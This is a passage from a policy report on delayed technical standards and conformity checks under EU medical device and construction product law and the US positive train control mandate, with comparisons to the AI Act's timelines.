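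The German notified body TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system for years. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. In February 2017 the Court of Justice held that the old law did not generally oblige notified bodies to make surprise visits or examine devices. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

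A better standard for breast implants would not have stopped this fraud, so the legislators concentrated on the checks. The main changes were these:

- All notified bodies had to apply for authorisation again, and experts from the Commission and other countries joined the national authority in examining them.
- They must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years.
- Manufacturers need stronger clinical evidence, and it is harder for them to rely on data about a competitor's similar device.
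- For certain high-risk devices, including most of the riskiest implants, a panel of independent experts reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

Some members of the European Parliament had wanted to go further. Citeline's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry* reports that in September 2013 the Parliament's public health committee backed a new review of high-risk devices before sale. The head of Eucomed, the industry association, called this a "PMA in disguise", referring to the premarket approval that American manufacturers need from their regulator. Under the final law, notified bodies still decide whether to certify high-risk devices.

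The change was greatest for diagnostic tests. The Commission estimated in 2021 that notified bodies had checked about 8 per cent of tests under the old law and would have to check about 80 per cent under the new one.

### Five dates for devices and tests

The legislators gave manufacturers three years to prepare for the new rules on devices and five years for the rules on tests, then changed the timetable four times.

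| Decision | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| April 2017 | Device rules apply from 26 May 2020, test rules from 26 May 2022 |
| April 2020 | Device rules apply from 26 May 2021 |
| January 2022 | Older tests can stay on sale until May 2025, 2026 or 2027, depending on risk |
| March 2023 | Older devices can stay on sale until the end of 2027 (higher risk) or 2028 (lower risk) |
| June 2024 | Older tests can stay on sale until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on risk |

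The legislators made the first change because hospitals and manufacturers had more urgent work during the COVID-19 pandemic. The later changes did not postpone the rules for new products. A device that first reached the market in 2022 had to meet the new requirements, while a competitor's older device could stay on sale with its old certificate, which would originally have expired by May 2024. In March 2023 the legislators also dropped the date by which shops and distributors had to sell their remaining stock of older devices and tests.

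The exemption for these older products, known as legacy devices, has more conditions than the AI Act's exemption for existing systems. Since May 2021, their manufacturers have had to follow the new rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting incidents. To benefit from the 2023 extension, a manufacturer normally had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with it by 26 September 2024. A device also loses the exemption if the manufacturer significantly changes its design or purpose. The AI Act's exemption does not require such monitoring or an application.

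### The request that CEN and CENELEC refused

Harmonised standards cited under the old laws gave no presumption of conformity under the new ones. The Commission therefore had to request new versions, but its request was still a draft more than two years after the regulations were adopted (Mulero, 2019, *EC Seeks Feedback on New and Revised MDR/IVDR Standards*). The Commission issued the request in May 2020, and CEN and CENELEC rejected it on 16 June.

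CEN and CENELEC objected mainly to two of the Commission's conditions, according to *Developments in the standardization request for harmonized standards*, an article from BSI, the British standards body. The Commission wanted the standards to cover only the legal requirements of the EU regulations, and to use no definitions that differed from those in EU law. But most European standards for medical devices are adopted from ISO and IEC, whose texts have to work in countries with different laws. CEN and CENELEC feared that the conditions would make the European versions differ from the international ones. A manufacturer might then have had to test the same device differently for different markets.

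The Commission notified a new draft in October 2020 and adopted the second request on 14 April 2021. The standards bodies accepted it in May, the month the device rules began to apply. AgencyIQ's *New MDR/IVDR standardization request adds standards, moves deadlines* reports that, under the new request, a standard can keep a definition that differs from EU law if an annex explains the difference. This seems a modest change for a dispute that caused an 11-month delay. The Commission could perhaps have found it earlier, since BSI reports that some committees had already added similar wording to their standards.

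Most of the standards would have been late even without the refusal. Mezher (2021), in *MDR/IVDR*, reports that the second request covered revisions of some 201 existing standards and 27 new ones, over three years. Manufacturers would therefore spend those three years under the new rules with an incomplete set of standards.

The Commission cited the first five standards for devices on 16 July 2021, seven weeks after the rules began to apply. Most of them concerned sterilisation. The total reached 14 in January 2022, when the Commission added the standard on quality management, and the one on risk management followed in May. The European Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024) reports that by October 2024 the Commission had cited 26 standards for devices, or 9 per cent of those it had requested, and 15 for tests, or 31 per cent. At the pace of the first three and a half years,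 citing the remaining device standards would take more than three decades.

The Commission accepted part of the blame for the delays, citing problems with its own consultants and its online platform for standards, and its long procedures for citation. It said CEN and CENELEC lacked money and experts and had equally long procedures. It also mentioned the difficulty of coordinating with ISO and IEC, and rulings of the Court of Justice. The dispute over copyright in harmonised standards affects medical devices more than most fields because so many of their standards are international.

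In May 2024 the Commission extended its request for standards to December 2028, and AgencyIQ reports a later draft that would add standards and move the deadlines again. The Commission has continued to cite standards. *Euro Roundup*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that manufacturers got five years to adapt to a standard on label symbols. Symbols are one of the few subjects on which a cited standard is compulsory for medical devices, so a new edition can force manufacturers to change their labels.

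### Late standards or too few notified bodies

The shortage of notified bodies is a better explanation for the extensions than the lack of harmonised standards. *Medical devices*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the extensions to that shortage and does not mention standards. However, in October 2024 the European Commission described the lack of harmonised standards as "one of the most significant problems" in carrying out the regulations.

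Unlike a baby monitor manufacturer, a pacemaker manufacturer needs a notified body whether or not there is a cited standard. Missing standards can slow the assessment, but they don't increase the number of pacemakers that need one.

Figures from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, show how the queue developed. The first column of the table counts all bodies authorised under the new rules. The other figures are cumulative totals of applications and certificates, and cover only Team-NB's members and the device regulation. They come from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

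| End of year | Authorised notified bodies | Applications | Certificates | Certificates as a share of applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 | 11% |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 | 19% |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 25% |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 34% |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 46% |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 54% |

Part of the growth comes from the association expanding from 16 members in 2020 to 41 in 2025. Its members now account for about four fifths of all certificates.

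If the device rules had started on the original date in May 2020, at most 18 notified bodies would have been ready. As of November 2022, more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire (McCarty, 2022, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*). Team-NB's members had issued fewer than 2,500 new certificates by the end of that year. No set of standards could have closed that gap by the May 2024 deadline, which legislators extended in March 2023.

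Notified bodies then sped up without waiting for the standards. In 2024 Team-NB's members issued almost as many certificates as in all previous years combined, although the Commission had cited less than a tenth of the standards it wanted for devices. Diagnostic tests also suggest that the pace of certification did not depend on the standards. The Commission had cited a much larger share of the standards for these tests, yet legislators gave older tests the latest deadlines. The comparison is rough because the new law sent many more tests to notified bodies.

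By 2025, however, manufacturers themselves accounted for much of the delay. The Commission pays for regular surveys of notified bodies, led by the Austrian public health institute. *Notified Bodies NB survey* (2025) contains the results of the 14th survey, in which all 51 bodies authorised at the time took part. By the end of February 2025, they had received 28,489 applications under the device regulation, issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*.

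IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60 per cent of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract when they had to assess both the manufacturer's quality system and the product, and 29 per cent took 19 to 24 months. On average, the file spent 58 per cent of this time with the manufacturer, for example while it answered questions, and 42 per cent with the notified body. Incomplete applications were the most common reason for rejection, at 39 per cent. Another 26 per cent of rejections concerned devices that the body had no authority to assess.

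Some of those applications may have been incomplete because applicants were unsure what the law requires, and more standards would have reduced that uncertainty. The surveys don't separate this cause from poor preparation.

In 2025 the notified bodies in Team-NB issued about 4,300 certificates, down from 4,800 in 2024, although the gap between applications and certificates widened to about 12,000. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reports that these bodies had reduced their staff because they had less work. This is probably because manufacturers with a signed contract and a deadline in 2027 or 2028 are in no hurry to finish their files. At the 2025 rate, notified bodies would need almost three years to clear the gap, and new applications keep arriving. The gap includes applications that bodies have rejected or manufacturers have withdrawn,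 so the real backlog is smaller. Even so, a rush towards the end of 2027 seems likely, and a body that has let staff go will struggle to handle it.

The interim deadlines of 2024 at least got manufacturers to apply. Team-NB's members received about 6,400 applications that year, more than in any other year, though the association also gained seven members. The Digital Omnibus on AI has no comparable interim deadline before December 2027. If an outside assessment of a biometric system takes as long as a medical device assessment, a provider that needs a certificate by then should have signed its contract by early November 2026.

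### International standards, guidance and common specifications

For most devices, the standards lacked legal status more than technical content. Almost nine in ten of the standards in the second request already existed in some version. Manufacturers had used the international standards on quality management, risk and sterilisation for years, and notified bodies knew how to check against them. JTC 21 has nothing comparable to draw on for subjects such as bias.

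The regulations also gave manufacturers a legal reason to use uncited standards, because manufacturers must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", roughly what experts currently accept as good practice. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), which national authorities wrote with the Commission as chair, notes that the term has no legal definition and that taking something into account is different from complying with it.

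Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, and the Commission has cited no standard for the pump's alarms. The company can follow the international standard on alarms, but it then has to show that this meets the legal requirements, for example through a more detailed risk assessment. Its notified body can't insist on any particular standard, though it must consider relevant cited standards, common specifications and guidance even if the company doesn't claim to follow them.

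ISO may publish a new edition of a standard while the Commission's list still contains the old one. The edition with legal effect may then no longer be the one that experts recommend. According to BSI, the Commission indicated that the newest edition should count as the state of the art, but not all notified bodies followed this approach. A company might therefore have to justify its choice of edition to one body and not to another. Citation is supposed to remove this uncertainty, but a slow citation process can create it in a field where editions change often.

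The Medical Device Coordination Group has filled other gaps with non-binding guidance. A legacy device keeps its exemption only if it doesn't change significantly. Under the guidance, a manufacturer can normally correct a software error without losing the exemption, but it can't add a new diagnostic function. AI providers still lack similar examples for their own exemption. Because guidance and standards can overlap, the Commission suggested in October 2024 comparing the group's work with that of the standards committees.

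The Commission has also adopted common specifications, which cover three main groups:

- hospitals and companies that clean single-use devices so that they can be used again (2020)
- high-risk tests, such as those for HIV, hepatitis and blood groups (2022)
- products without a medical purpose that work like medical devices, such as coloured contact lenses, wrinkle fillers and lasers for hair removal (2022)

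These texts are more binding on manufacturers than a harmonised standard, because a manufacturer must follow them unless it can show that its own solution is at least as safe.

The specifications for products without a medical purpose show what can happen when the state writes the technical rules itself. Under the law, sellers' duties could not start until the Commission had adopted the specifications. They were due by May 2021, but the Commission adopted them in December 2022. Sellers of wrinkle fillers and similar products therefore did not have to meet the new rules until June 2023, two years after manufacturers of new medical devices. In 2025 the Commission proposed a similar link for high-risk AI, but with a latest start date. The device regulation set no such date for these products, so the Commission's delay prolonged the period without protection.

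CEN and CENELEC (2026) addressed common specifications in their recommendations on revising the regulations. They have an interest in this, since every specification the Commission writes deals with something a standard could have covered.

### Old devices on sale and useful devices withdrawn

Delay can harm patients because a dangerous device may stay on sale until someone examines it under the stricter rules. Patients may also lose access to a good device if the EU enforces the rules before manufacturers and notified bodies are ready.

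A high-risk implant certified under the old rules in spring 2021 can stay on sale until the end of 2027 without a notified body accepting its clinical evidence under the new rules. Some of these implants were approved partly based on data about a similar device. However, checks under the old rules were stronger by then than in PIP's time. In 2013 the Commission tightened the supervision of notified bodies and recommended surprise visits, and most certificates still in use were issued after those reforms.

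A long record on the market is also weaker reassurance than it seems. PIP sold its implants for years before the inspection in 2010. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of ventilators and sleep apnoea devices because foam inside them could break down and patients could inhale the particles. It had sold such devices since 2009. Whether the foam made people ill is disputed. The extensions did not cause the problem, because almost all the devices were already in use, but neither the old certificates nor a decade of sales had revealed the fault in time.

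There is no well-known case of a patient injured by a device that was on sale only because of an extension, but this is weak evidence of safety. A single manufacturer or hospital may see only a few failures, and the EU database meant to combine incident reports is still incomplete. Four of its six parts became compulsory in May 2026, but the part for incidents did not. Even a good count of injuries would not show which ones the stricter assessment would have prevented.

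The evidence that devices have become unavailable is broader, but the scale of the problem is just as hard to measure. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the reform, states that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices emerged once the new laws began to apply, and that the structural problems behind them harm the quality of healthcare and patient safety. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that an evaluation of the regulations also found delays in patients' access to devices. The industry association MedTech Europe (2025) blames the regulations for "reduced availability of products for patients". Its members would gain from lighter rules, but the governments in the Council have less reason to exaggerate.

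None of these accounts includes a count of the devices that have left the market or the patients who went without treatment. Counting certificates wouldn't give the number of devices either, because one certificate can cover many. Manufacturers also drop products for ordinary reasons, such as poor sales, and may find it convenient to blame the law.

Devices for children and for rare diseases are likely to be withdrawn first, because they sell in small numbers. Suppose a company makes a heart catheter for newborn babies and sells a few hundred a year. A new certificate may cost it about as much as one for a catheter that it sells by the hundred thousand. The company may stop making the newborn catheter even if it is safe, and surgeons may have no good alternative.

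Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to give six months' warning if they expect to stop supplying a device and the interruption could cause serious harm. This gives hospitals time to look for alternatives. If authorities published the number of warnings and the reasons for them, they would also provide the first systematic evidence of what the regulations have removed from the market.

The 2023 extension was probably right, given how many certificates were about to expire. Enforcing the May 2024 deadline would have removed devices from the market because their manufacturers had not secured a notified body, whether or not the devices were dangerous. The legislators also gave the riskiest devices the earlier of the two new deadlines and kept the duties to monitor devices and report incidents. But three and a half years was a long extension for implants, and the slowdown of 2025 suggests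 that some manufacturers have used it to put off the work.

### The reform proposed in December 2025

The extensions gave manufacturers more time but did not make the assessments cheaper or more predictable. In October 2024 the European Parliament called for changes to the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The Commission proposed a reform on 16 December 2025.

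Under the proposal, devices that use well-established technology would face lighter requirements, and devices for rare diseases and breakthrough treatments would have their own route to market. Small manufacturers would pay lower fees. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) adds that notified bodies would have to finish their assessments by set deadlines. These deadlines would address only part of the delay, because the manufacturer has the file for more than half of the time.

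As with the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed the reform without an impact assessment, arguing that the law's main features would stay the same. It did carry out an evaluation and estimate the savings. According to the Council of the EU, national governments broadly support the proposal, but several worry about the combined effect of so many simplifications on safety. Several also fear that lower fees could hurt the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small firms themselves. This objection is serious because losing notified bodies would bring back the shortage that caused the extensions.

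By early December 2026, Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. In June, the full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported a vote in December, but this may have been the committee's vote. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

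The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements. Parliament and the Council decided against this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, so the duties for high-risk AI in devices are still due to apply in August 2028. Several governments still supported the Commission's idea in the June 2026 talks on the device reform.

The deadline for the riskiest legacy devices is 31 December 2027. If legislators finish the reform during 2027, a manufacturer with an unfinished application will have to decide whether to complete it under the current rules or wait for easier ones. Many will be tempted to wait, and legislators may then face requests for another extension.

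## Construction products

Unlike a provider of high-risk AI, a manufacturer of cement, insulation or windows must use the harmonised standard for its product once the Commission has cited it. When a revision is late, the old edition stays compulsory, however outdated it is. The cement industry, for example, still uses a standard from 2011.

### Compulsory standards

The EU's first law on construction products, a 1988 directive, left standards voluntary. A 2011 regulation made cited standards compulsory. A new regulation, adopted in November 2024, has largely replaced it since January 2026. Under the new regulation, the Commission adopts a legal act to make each standard compulsory.

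Construction product laws exist mainly so that products can be sold across borders. A standard describes how to measure a product's performance, such as how a panel reacts to fire or how well it insulates, and the manufacturer declares the results. The CE marking on the panel indicates that it performs as declared, but doesn't show that it is safe enough for every building. The European Commission acknowledged in its 2022 proposal for the new regulation that people often misunderstand the marking.

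Member states decide how safe buildings must be. A national building code might require a certain fire rating for panels in a stairwell, and the builder uses the declared rating to choose panels that meet the requirement. This works only if the standard measures the properties the building code regulates.

| Situation | High-risk AI | Construction products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No standard exists | The legal requirements apply anyway | National rules apply, unless the manufacturer obtains an individual European assessment |
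| The standard is out of date | The provider may use a newer method and prove that it complies | The manufacturer must use the old standard |
| The standard omits a hazard | The legal requirements can still cover the hazard | National authorities can't make the manufacturer test for it |

### The youth centre in Dublin

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016) arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. Irish Asphalt supplied crushed rock for the layer beneath the floors. After the builder, James Elliott Construction, finished the work, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. The rock contained the mineral pyrite and had expanded with moisture, a process that Keating Chambers' *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt* (2014) calls "pyrite heave". The builder spent €1.5 million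 on repairs and tried to recover the money from Irish Asphalt in 2008.

In 2011 the Irish High Court found for the builder. Tests showed that the sulphur content of rock taken from the building did not meet the Irish version of the harmonised standard EN 13242, and the court held that Irish Asphalt had failed to supply goods of "merchantable quality". On appeal, the Supreme Court had to consider whether a buyer could prove a breach of the standard only with the tests named in it, carried out when the supplier produced or delivered the rock. A builder who discovers the problem years later, under a finished floor, couldn't meet such a requirement. The Supreme Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which first had to decide whether it could interpret a document written by a private organisation.

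The Court of Justice held in October 2016 that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference had been published in the Official Journal, because such a standard "forms part of EU law". A product that followed the standard was presumed to meet EU requirements and could be sold throughout the EU. The Court also pointed out that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting of harmonised standards and decides whether to publish their references.

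The ruling favoured the builder on the dispute itself. An Irish court did not have to follow the standard on how or when a defect in the rock had to be proved, and the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the rock was of merchantable quality under Irish law. Buyers of a faulty product can therefore still rely on ordinary sales law, though only after the damage has occurred.

The ruling had wider consequences because it made the European Commission answerable for texts that it doesn't write. Cuccuru argues in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* that it opened the way for courts to become more involved in standardisation. In its reply to the Ombudsman about AI, the Commission listed what it had changed since the judgment. It had revised its template for standardisation requests, given officials guidance on what to verify before citation, and moved citations from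 the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section. It also listed its handbook on standardisation, but the edition it cited dates from 2015, a year before the judgment, so the Commission had probably begun to tighten its approach before James Elliott.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set out the conditions that cement standards must meet in such a legal check. A standard may not define legal terms of its own, impose duties on companies or authorities, or refer to national provisions. If it refers to another standard, such as a test method, it must give the date of the edition. Otherwise, a private committee could change a legal duty by publishing a new version of the test.

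### The backlog

In its 2022 proposal, the European Commission wrote that it could "rarely" cite the construction standards drafted in recent years, "mainly due to legal deficiencies". The European Parliament complained in March 2021 that only 12 of the 444 harmonised standards for construction products were new since the 2011 regulation. That figure doesn't show how many drafts CEN offered and the Commission rejected. According to Parltrack, which follows the Parliament's work, members blamed the time needed to develop and cite standards, unclear law and a lack of productive dialogue.

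To clear the backlog, the Commission started a programme in 2020 to replace its old standardisation requests, some of which dated from the 1990s. National governments and industry first agree on what each group of standards must cover, and the Commission then writes a new request. The Commission's *(First) CPR Working Plan for 2026-2029* (2025) reports that work had begun on 14 of the 36 product families by early 2025. The Commission had adopted three requests, covering 21 harmonised standards. It expects new standards for doors and windows to become compulsory in 2029, and work on power cables will not begin until then.

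### The cement standard

EN 197-1, the standard for common cements, lists the permitted types of cement and limits how much of each ingredient they may contain. The main ingredient is clinker, which manufacturers make by heating limestone and other minerals in a kiln. This releases large amounts of carbon dioxide, so newer cements replace part of the clinker with materials such as slag, ground limestone or recycled concrete.

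CEN drafted a revision that would have added some of these cements, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 197-1* describes, but the Commission never cited the revision. In *Construction Products Regulation*, the industry association Cembureau complains that the revision has dragged on for more than a decade, and blames legal conditions that the Commission introduced after the *James Elliott* case and two cases involving Germany.

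The cement committee's old request, which dated from 1997 and applied until 2025, was another obstacle. A working group led by France and the Commission explained in *Conclusions and recommendations from the Workstream 6 on Low-carbon cements* (European Commission, 2024) that EN 197-6, a standard on cement made with recycled concrete, fell outside that request. The Commission therefore could not have cited the standard even if it had been drafted flawlessly.

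The new request followed on 28 July 2025 and set a deadline of 30 June 2027 for EN 197-1. A draft opened for comment in July 2026, according to BSI's *BS EN 197-1 Cement* (2026), and the Commission plans to make the finished standard compulsory by the end of 2027. By then the 2011 edition will have been in use for 16 years.

Manufacturers of newer cements did not all wait. The table shows how a cement can reach the market.

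| Route | Example | CE marking | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cited standard | Common cements in EN 197-1 | Yes | New mixtures must wait for a revision |
| European standard without citation | Cements in EN 197-5 and EN 197-6 | No | Each country decides where builders may use the cement |
| Individual European assessment | Ecocem's ACT cement | Yes, once the process is complete | Usually slower and more expensive |

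Cembureau's members chose the second route. They gave up on citation and obtained EN 197-5 and EN 197-6 after about two years' work on each. But a company that makes a cement from 70 per cent clinker and 30 per cent recycled concrete, as EN 197-6 permits, still has to convince one national committee after another. Its customers make concrete, and the European concrete standard isn't harmonised, so each country has its own version with its own list of suitable cements. The EEB (2026), a federation of environmental groups, argues that these national rules mainly protect the cements that local producers already make, although climates and building traditions do differ.

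Ecocem, which makes low-carbon cement, took the third route. It received a technical assessment of its ACT cement in December 2023. But it could not apply for the CE marking until the Commission cited the document that sets out how to assess such cements, according to CemNet's *European Assessment Document marks major milestone for low carbon cement technologies*. The Commission did so only in December 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). The two-year wait delayed a product whose emissions are up to 70 per cent lower than those of conventional cement, according to Global Cement's *New European Assessment Document secures regulatory clarity for Ecocem*. Other manufacturers told the French-led working group that this route takes longer, costs more and often leads to only limited market access.

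The delay's effect on the climate is easier to estimate than its cost to companies. Researchers from the cement industry calculated that low-clinker cements could save 127 kg of carbon dioxide per tonne, about a fifth of average emissions, according to Global Cement's *Ternary cement advocates call on authorities to accelerate standardisation*. The EU uses about 170 million tonnes of cement a year, so replacing a tenth of it with these cements would save about 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually. The late standard caused only part of the lost saving, because some of these cements did reach the market and others might have sold slowly anyway.

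Safety is a reason to test new cements thoroughly. Engineers lack the decades of experience with them that they have with the cements in the 2011 edition, and a manufacturer cannot recall a cement that turns out to weaken after 20 years in a bridge. But much of the delay had nothing to do with testing.

### Strict checks or poor drafts

Cembureau attributes the backlog to the Commission, which attributes it to the drafts. In a response to the Commission, published in ZKG as *Harmonised cement standards for the single market*, Cembureau argued that legal issues should not drive the work. It wanted CEN to have full responsibility for technical content, with only marginal oversight by the Commission. It also asked for reliable guidance on drafting standards. The Commission and CEN had planned such guidance years earlier.

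Each of the uncited cement standards took two years, which suggests that engineering was not the main obstacle. This doesn't show that the legal checks were too strict, since a voluntary standard doesn't have to pass them. When a standard is compulsory, it seems reasonable to insist that a private committee not invent legal duties and that the text make clear which test applies.

The Commission is easier to fault for its outdated requests. Its 1997 request for cement standards was written for the old directive, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it 14 years after the 2011 regulation. Standards for concrete components such as precast beams were based on a 1994 request, as the European Commission (2025) acknowledged when it replaced that request. Drafters had to satisfy the 2011 regulation while working from instructions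 written for the old directive. JTC 21 had a milder form of this problem with its first AI request, which lasted about two years.

EEB argues that the law calls for performance-based standards, which would admit any cement that passes the tests, but that committees dominated by clinker producers keep drafting standards that prescribe ingredients. Such standards do restrict competition, but they can't explain the whole backlog. The Commission's own 2025 request defines common cement by ten permitted combinations of ingredients and excludes all others, so the Commission evidently doesn't regard prescribing ingredients as a legal defect in itself.

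Both sides probably contributed. The Commission could have provided clear guidance and up-to-date requests much sooner, and doing so would have prevented many of the faulty drafts.

### Germany's extra safety requirements

Germany used to require additional tests and a national mark, the Ü mark, for some construction products that already had the CE marking. It considered the European standards for them incomplete. The standard for mineral wool insulation, for example, had no test for smouldering. The Commission argued that a second round of tests created barriers to trade, according to KHL's *Court rules against Germany*.

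In *Case C-100/13* (2014), usually known as Commission v Germany, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the German rules on pipe seals, mineral wool, and doors and gates. A member state that finds a harmonised standard inadequate has to object through EU procedures and may not add requirements on its own. The judgment was based on the old directive, but BFT International's *ECJ judgement on C-100/13* notes that the same principle applies under the 2011 regulation.

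Germany then used the official procedure to object to the standards for sports and wooden floors, which did not properly cover harmful emissions. The Commission rejected its objections, and Germany sued. In *Construction products*, the environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) argued that companies fitting floors in nurseries and gyms could no longer check whether the floors released substances harmful to health. The General Court dismissed the case in April 2019 (EUWID, *ECG confirms European harmonisation of standards*, 2019), and Germany lost its appeal in December 2020.

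A gap in a construction standard can be more dangerous than having no standard. If a standard under the AI Act overlooks a hazard, the Act's own requirements still apply, but the 2011 construction law sets no such requirements for flooring. A national authority can limit pollution in a finished nursery, but it can't make the manufacturer of a CE-marked floor measure its emissions.

Germany changed its building law in 2016 to put its requirements on buildings instead of products. The environment agency Umweltbundesamt explains that additional technical documentation can cover a characteristic that a standard omits. Builders can refuse to buy a floor without these documents, which puts some pressure on manufacturers to supply them. But this approach also shifts the work of checking products from an authority to thousands of builders, some of whom won't know what to ask for.

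The ban on national additions is sound in purpose because a small manufacturer might never sell outside its own country if all 27 countries could add a test. But the ban is safe only if the EU corrects incomplete standards quickly, which it didn't do during the backlog. The European Commission reported in 2022 that member states were still using national marks and approvals in breach of the law, so some of the protection people had in those years was probably illegal.

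### The Commission's new powers

The 2024 regulation gives the Commission several ways to act when standards fail. Under Article 6 it can write the technical specifications itself, for example if CEN refuses a request or doesn't deliver. It can make a standard compulsory with restrictions, and ask EOTA, the organisation behind the individual assessments, to develop a method for a new type of product. It can also set safety and environmental requirements for the products themselves, which the 2011 regulation did not allow.

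The Commission soon had an opportunity to use Article 6 for cement. In February 2025 it drafted a request that included a standard for alkali-activated cement, which manufacturers can make from industrial by-products such as slag. The cement committee at CEN refused to write standards for several new cements because it considered the technologies immature, according to ECOS's *Joint Letter on the Draft Standardisation Request for cement* (2025). By April the Commission had reduced its request to a technical report, which gives manufacturers no route to the CE marking. The letter's 19 signatories blamed pressure from the traditional cement industry and asked the Commission to write the standard itself if CEN kept refusing. They pointed out that alkali-activated cements are more than 50 years old and that the United Kingdom and the United States already have standards for them.

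In July the Commission kept the technical report, due at the end of 2027. Its more ambitious working plan of December 2025 set early 2026 for assessment methods for innovative and alkali-activated cements, and late 2027 for a request to CEN for a full standard on alkali-activated cement. The Commission would then be asking for the standard again, almost three years after its first draft. It may have had little choice, because much of the expertise needed to write a cement standard is in the committee that refused.

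The working plan to 2029 does not schedule any standards written by the Commission under Article 6. The first product safety requirements are planned for glass in 2028 and for door and window fittings on escape routes in 2029. The Commission plans to request a standard on fire tests for façades in 2027. It plans to request new standards for floors in the same year, ten years after Germany went to court over their emissions.

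## Automatic train-stopping systems on US railways

In October 2008 the US Congress ordered railways to install equipment that brakes a train when its driver makes a dangerous mistake. The deadline was the end of 2015, and the railways finished at the end of 2020. As with the AI Act, the duty came before all the technical specifications were ready. The evidence of harm is better than in the European cases, because official investigators examined the crashes and identified those the equipment could have prevented.

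### The system and the 2008 law

The equipment, called positive train control, must prevent collisions between trains and derailments caused by excess speed. It must also stop a train from entering a closed work zone or running through a switch left in the wrong position. *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes the design that the largest freight railways chose. Before departure, a central computer called the back office server sends the locomotive a map of the track, the speed limits and permission to travel to a certain point. On the way, the locomotive's computer finds its position by satellite and receives radio messages about the signals and switches ahead. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver when necessary and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time.

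The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, first called for automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut killed four people in 1969. But the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, told Congress in 2004 that the costs outweighed the direct safety benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). The following year, a train in South Carolina ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked train, releasing chlorine that killed nine people.

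The House of Representatives then voted for a deadline of 2014, and the Senate voted for a narrower requirement by 2018, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015). On 12 September 2008, before the two chambers had agreed on a final text, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, missed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The president signed the law five weeks later. It set the deadline at the end of 2015 and left out a House clause that would have let the government grant two-year extensions.

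### Why the railways were late

The regulator issued its technical requirements in January 2010 and has not fundamentally changed them since. But American railways often run trains on each other's track, and the law required one company's equipment to work with another's. The four largest freight railways set up a committee to write standards for this. According to GAO's *Rail Safety* (2010), those standards, the software and the radios were still unfinished in December 2010. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reports that, with less than four months left before the deadline, the industry had completed 27 of 34 standards.

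Railways had to submit their installation plans by April 2010, long before they had these standards. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Implementation Status, Issues, and Impacts* (2012), all the railways promised in their plans to finish by 2015, but they assumed that no technical or organisational problems would arise.

In 2015 GAO asked 29 railways what was delaying them or might do so. They could name several problems.

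| Problem | Railways that named it |
| --- | --- |
| Putting the parts together and testing them on the track | 22 |
| Developing components, including the back office server | 21 |
| The regulator's limited staff | 21 |
| Making different railways' systems work together | 19 |
| Dependence on a larger railway's schedule | 16 |
| Approval of radio masts | 8 |
| Radio spectrum | 7 |

Late specifications were probably a minor cause of the delay, though these figures don't show how many months each problem added. Even among the 19 railways that named interoperability as a problem, not all were waiting for standards. Some had neighbours that were further behind or were installing a different system, and a finished standard would not have equipped those neighbours' trains.

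The main difficulty was that the products didn't exist yet. The system needed more than 20 major components, many of them new, and the final version of the back office server slipped from 2014 to late 2015. One small railway found thousands of defects in testing. Missing specifications may have delayed some of this development, so the two causes can't be completely separated.

Slow starts also mattered, since the four largest freight railways were all waiting for the same standards but made different progress. BNSF had been developing a system since 2002, and in 2013 it was the only one of the four that still expected to finish on time. By July 2015 it had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives. CSX had equipped 812 of 3,900, while Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern had installed some of the parts but had not fully equipped any of their almost 10,000. By 2015, however, BNSF no longer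 expected to meet the deadline either.

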